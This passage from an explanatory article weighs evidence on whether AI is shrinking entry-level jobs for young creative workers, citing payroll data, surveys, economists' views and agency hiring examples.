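| Share of workers with a college education | −9.1 points |
| Both of these and sensitivity to interest rates | −8.0 points (not statistically significant) |

Controlling for education halves the gap. Employers may have become less interested in graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The results are more limited for commercial artists because the exposure scores measure exposure to language models, and the sample includes few firms with fewer than ten employees, which leaves out most small studios.

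Anthropic found some support for this in a separate source, a government household survey. The rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by 14 percent since 2022, though the result is barely statistically significant. Their unemployment rate hadn't risen, perhaps because some stayed in education or took other jobs.

### Evidence that beginners still have a way in

The economist Anders Humlum argues in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that if AI is replacing beginners, companies that rely heavily on it should be hiring fewer of them. Ramp found 12 percent more entry-level staff at the companies that spend the most on AI, which suggests the opposite, though those companies may have been growing anyway. Beginners can also lose out at firms that buy little AI. For example, an agency needs fewer juniors if its clients use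 AI to generate their own banners.

The New York Fed's finding that junior and senior postings fell in parallel also counts against AI as the main cause. Bloomberry, by contrast, found larger drops at lower ranks, with postings down 9 percent for staff without managerial duties, 5.7 percent for managers and 1.7 percent for directors and above. However, the first group includes experienced retouchers, so these figures compare ranks rather than levels of experience.

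In the same OPB article, the economist David Deming blames remote work, which makes beginners harder to train and lets employers recruit experienced people from anywhere. The payroll study suggests that remote work explains only a small part of the gap, since accounting for it narrows the gap by less than three points.

Some agencies are still hiring juniors. Salt XC took on 100 people in two months, most of them at entry level, Ad Age reported. At the agency PMG, 80 of the 190 posts filled in 2025 went to people early in their careers, according to Digiday's *‘There’s no room for purists’*. But PMG focused its hiring on software development, engineering and AI automation, which is of little help to a young illustrator. Hiring at a few growing agencies also can't offset a fall in the share of young staff across the industry.

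According to the accounting firm PwC, entry-level work has survived but changed into work that young workers can't get (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Entry-level work didn’t disappear, PwC finds with ‘seniorization.’*). This would explain both the remaining vacancies and the beginners' complaints. Zalando's advertisement for an experienced retoucher is an example of this change.

AI could also shorten training. According to an article published by the World Economic Forum, it gives newcomers instant access to expertise that used to take years to acquire, so they can move into more valuable roles sooner. A junior designer can now compare 50 layouts in a morning instead of drawing two. But she learns little from the comparison unless someone explains why most of them are wrong. That takes time from the art director, whom the agency now expects to handle more campaigns.
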